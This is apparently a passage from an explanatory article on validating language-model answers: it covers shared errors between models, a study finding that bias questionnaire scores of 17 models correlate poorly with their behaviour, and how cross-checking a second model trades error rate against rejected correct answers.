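| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48 to 63 per cent). When it agreed with Haiku or Sonnet, the shared answer was wrong somewhere between a third and just under half of the time. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also shared errors on the finance questions.

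A few of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and on one of them every model chose D where the key had B.

An outside source differs most from the model if it does not draw on the text the model was trained on. For the canal, a checker could look for a newspaper from the week it opened. A web page is a weaker check if its author copied the year from an encyclopedia that was also in the training text, because a mistake in the encyclopedia would put the same wrong year in both the page and the model's answer.

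### Stable questionnaires, different behaviour

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* examined both reliability and validity, the two ends of Campbell and Fiske's continuum, in 17 models. It used three questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values that were designed for people, and first measured how often a model's answers stayed the same when something about the questions changed.

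The study compared how consistently models and people answered reworded items. GPT-5 rephrased the items, two researchers corrected the new wording, and 150 people in the United States answered both versions. Most models were about as consistent as these people. Gemma 3 1B and 4B fell below the human range on the racism questionnaire, as did Llama 3.1 8B and a model called Centaur on some runs. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged for most models. Reversing the order of the answer scale had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the racism one.

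The study then compared the scores with what the models did when users asked for help. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving to a city. For moral values, they gave advice on dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated negatively or only weakly positively with this behaviour. On sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models that behaved worst tended to have scores indicating the least bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words such as "warm" and "generous".

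Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47 across the models. The researchers treat this as convergent validity because the two prejudices also go together in people. In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, however, it is a correlation between different traits measured by the same method, like the 0.50 between the school's two written tests. A model trained to reject offensive statements would score low on both questionnaires, regardless of how it wrote letters or recommended neighbourhoods. The researchers suggest that such training may explain the gap between scores and behaviour. Also, because there were only 17 models, several from the same families, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

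A tester who had only reworded the items would have found most models as consistent as people and might have trusted the scores.

### When the questions differ

The poor correlation is hard to interpret because the reference letters differ from the questionnaire in almost every way. Either the questionnaire or the count of stereotyped words may be a bad measure of sexism in models. The opinions a model states may also be unrelated to how it writes letters. The study used one task for each questionnaire, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

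Smaller changes raise the same problem. Some of Imel and Qi's negated versions of real claims differ from the originals in tense or in how definite they are, so the two probabilities need not add up to 1. An added sentence can also contain a hint. Wu and colleagues found that their added sentences did not systematically raise or lower the number of correct answers to the statistics questions, but some sentences could still have helped and others misled.

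This also leads the checker to reject some correct answers, as the earlier example with 1,000 questions shows. After any number of paraphrases, she was left with 860 unanimous answers, 60 of them false beliefs. Suppose she now puts those 860 questions to a second model. It shares 25 of the false beliefs and gives a different answer to the other 35. It also differs on 80 of the 800 questions that the first model got right, because it is mistaken or takes the question in another sense. If she accepts only the 745 answers on which the models agree, her error rate falls from 7.0 to 3.4 per cent, but 80 of the 115 answers she rejects were right.

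She can resolve some of those 80 by checking whether the two models answered the same question, as with the earlier wording that called the canal "ready". If they did, at least one of them is wrong, and she needs another source to find out which.
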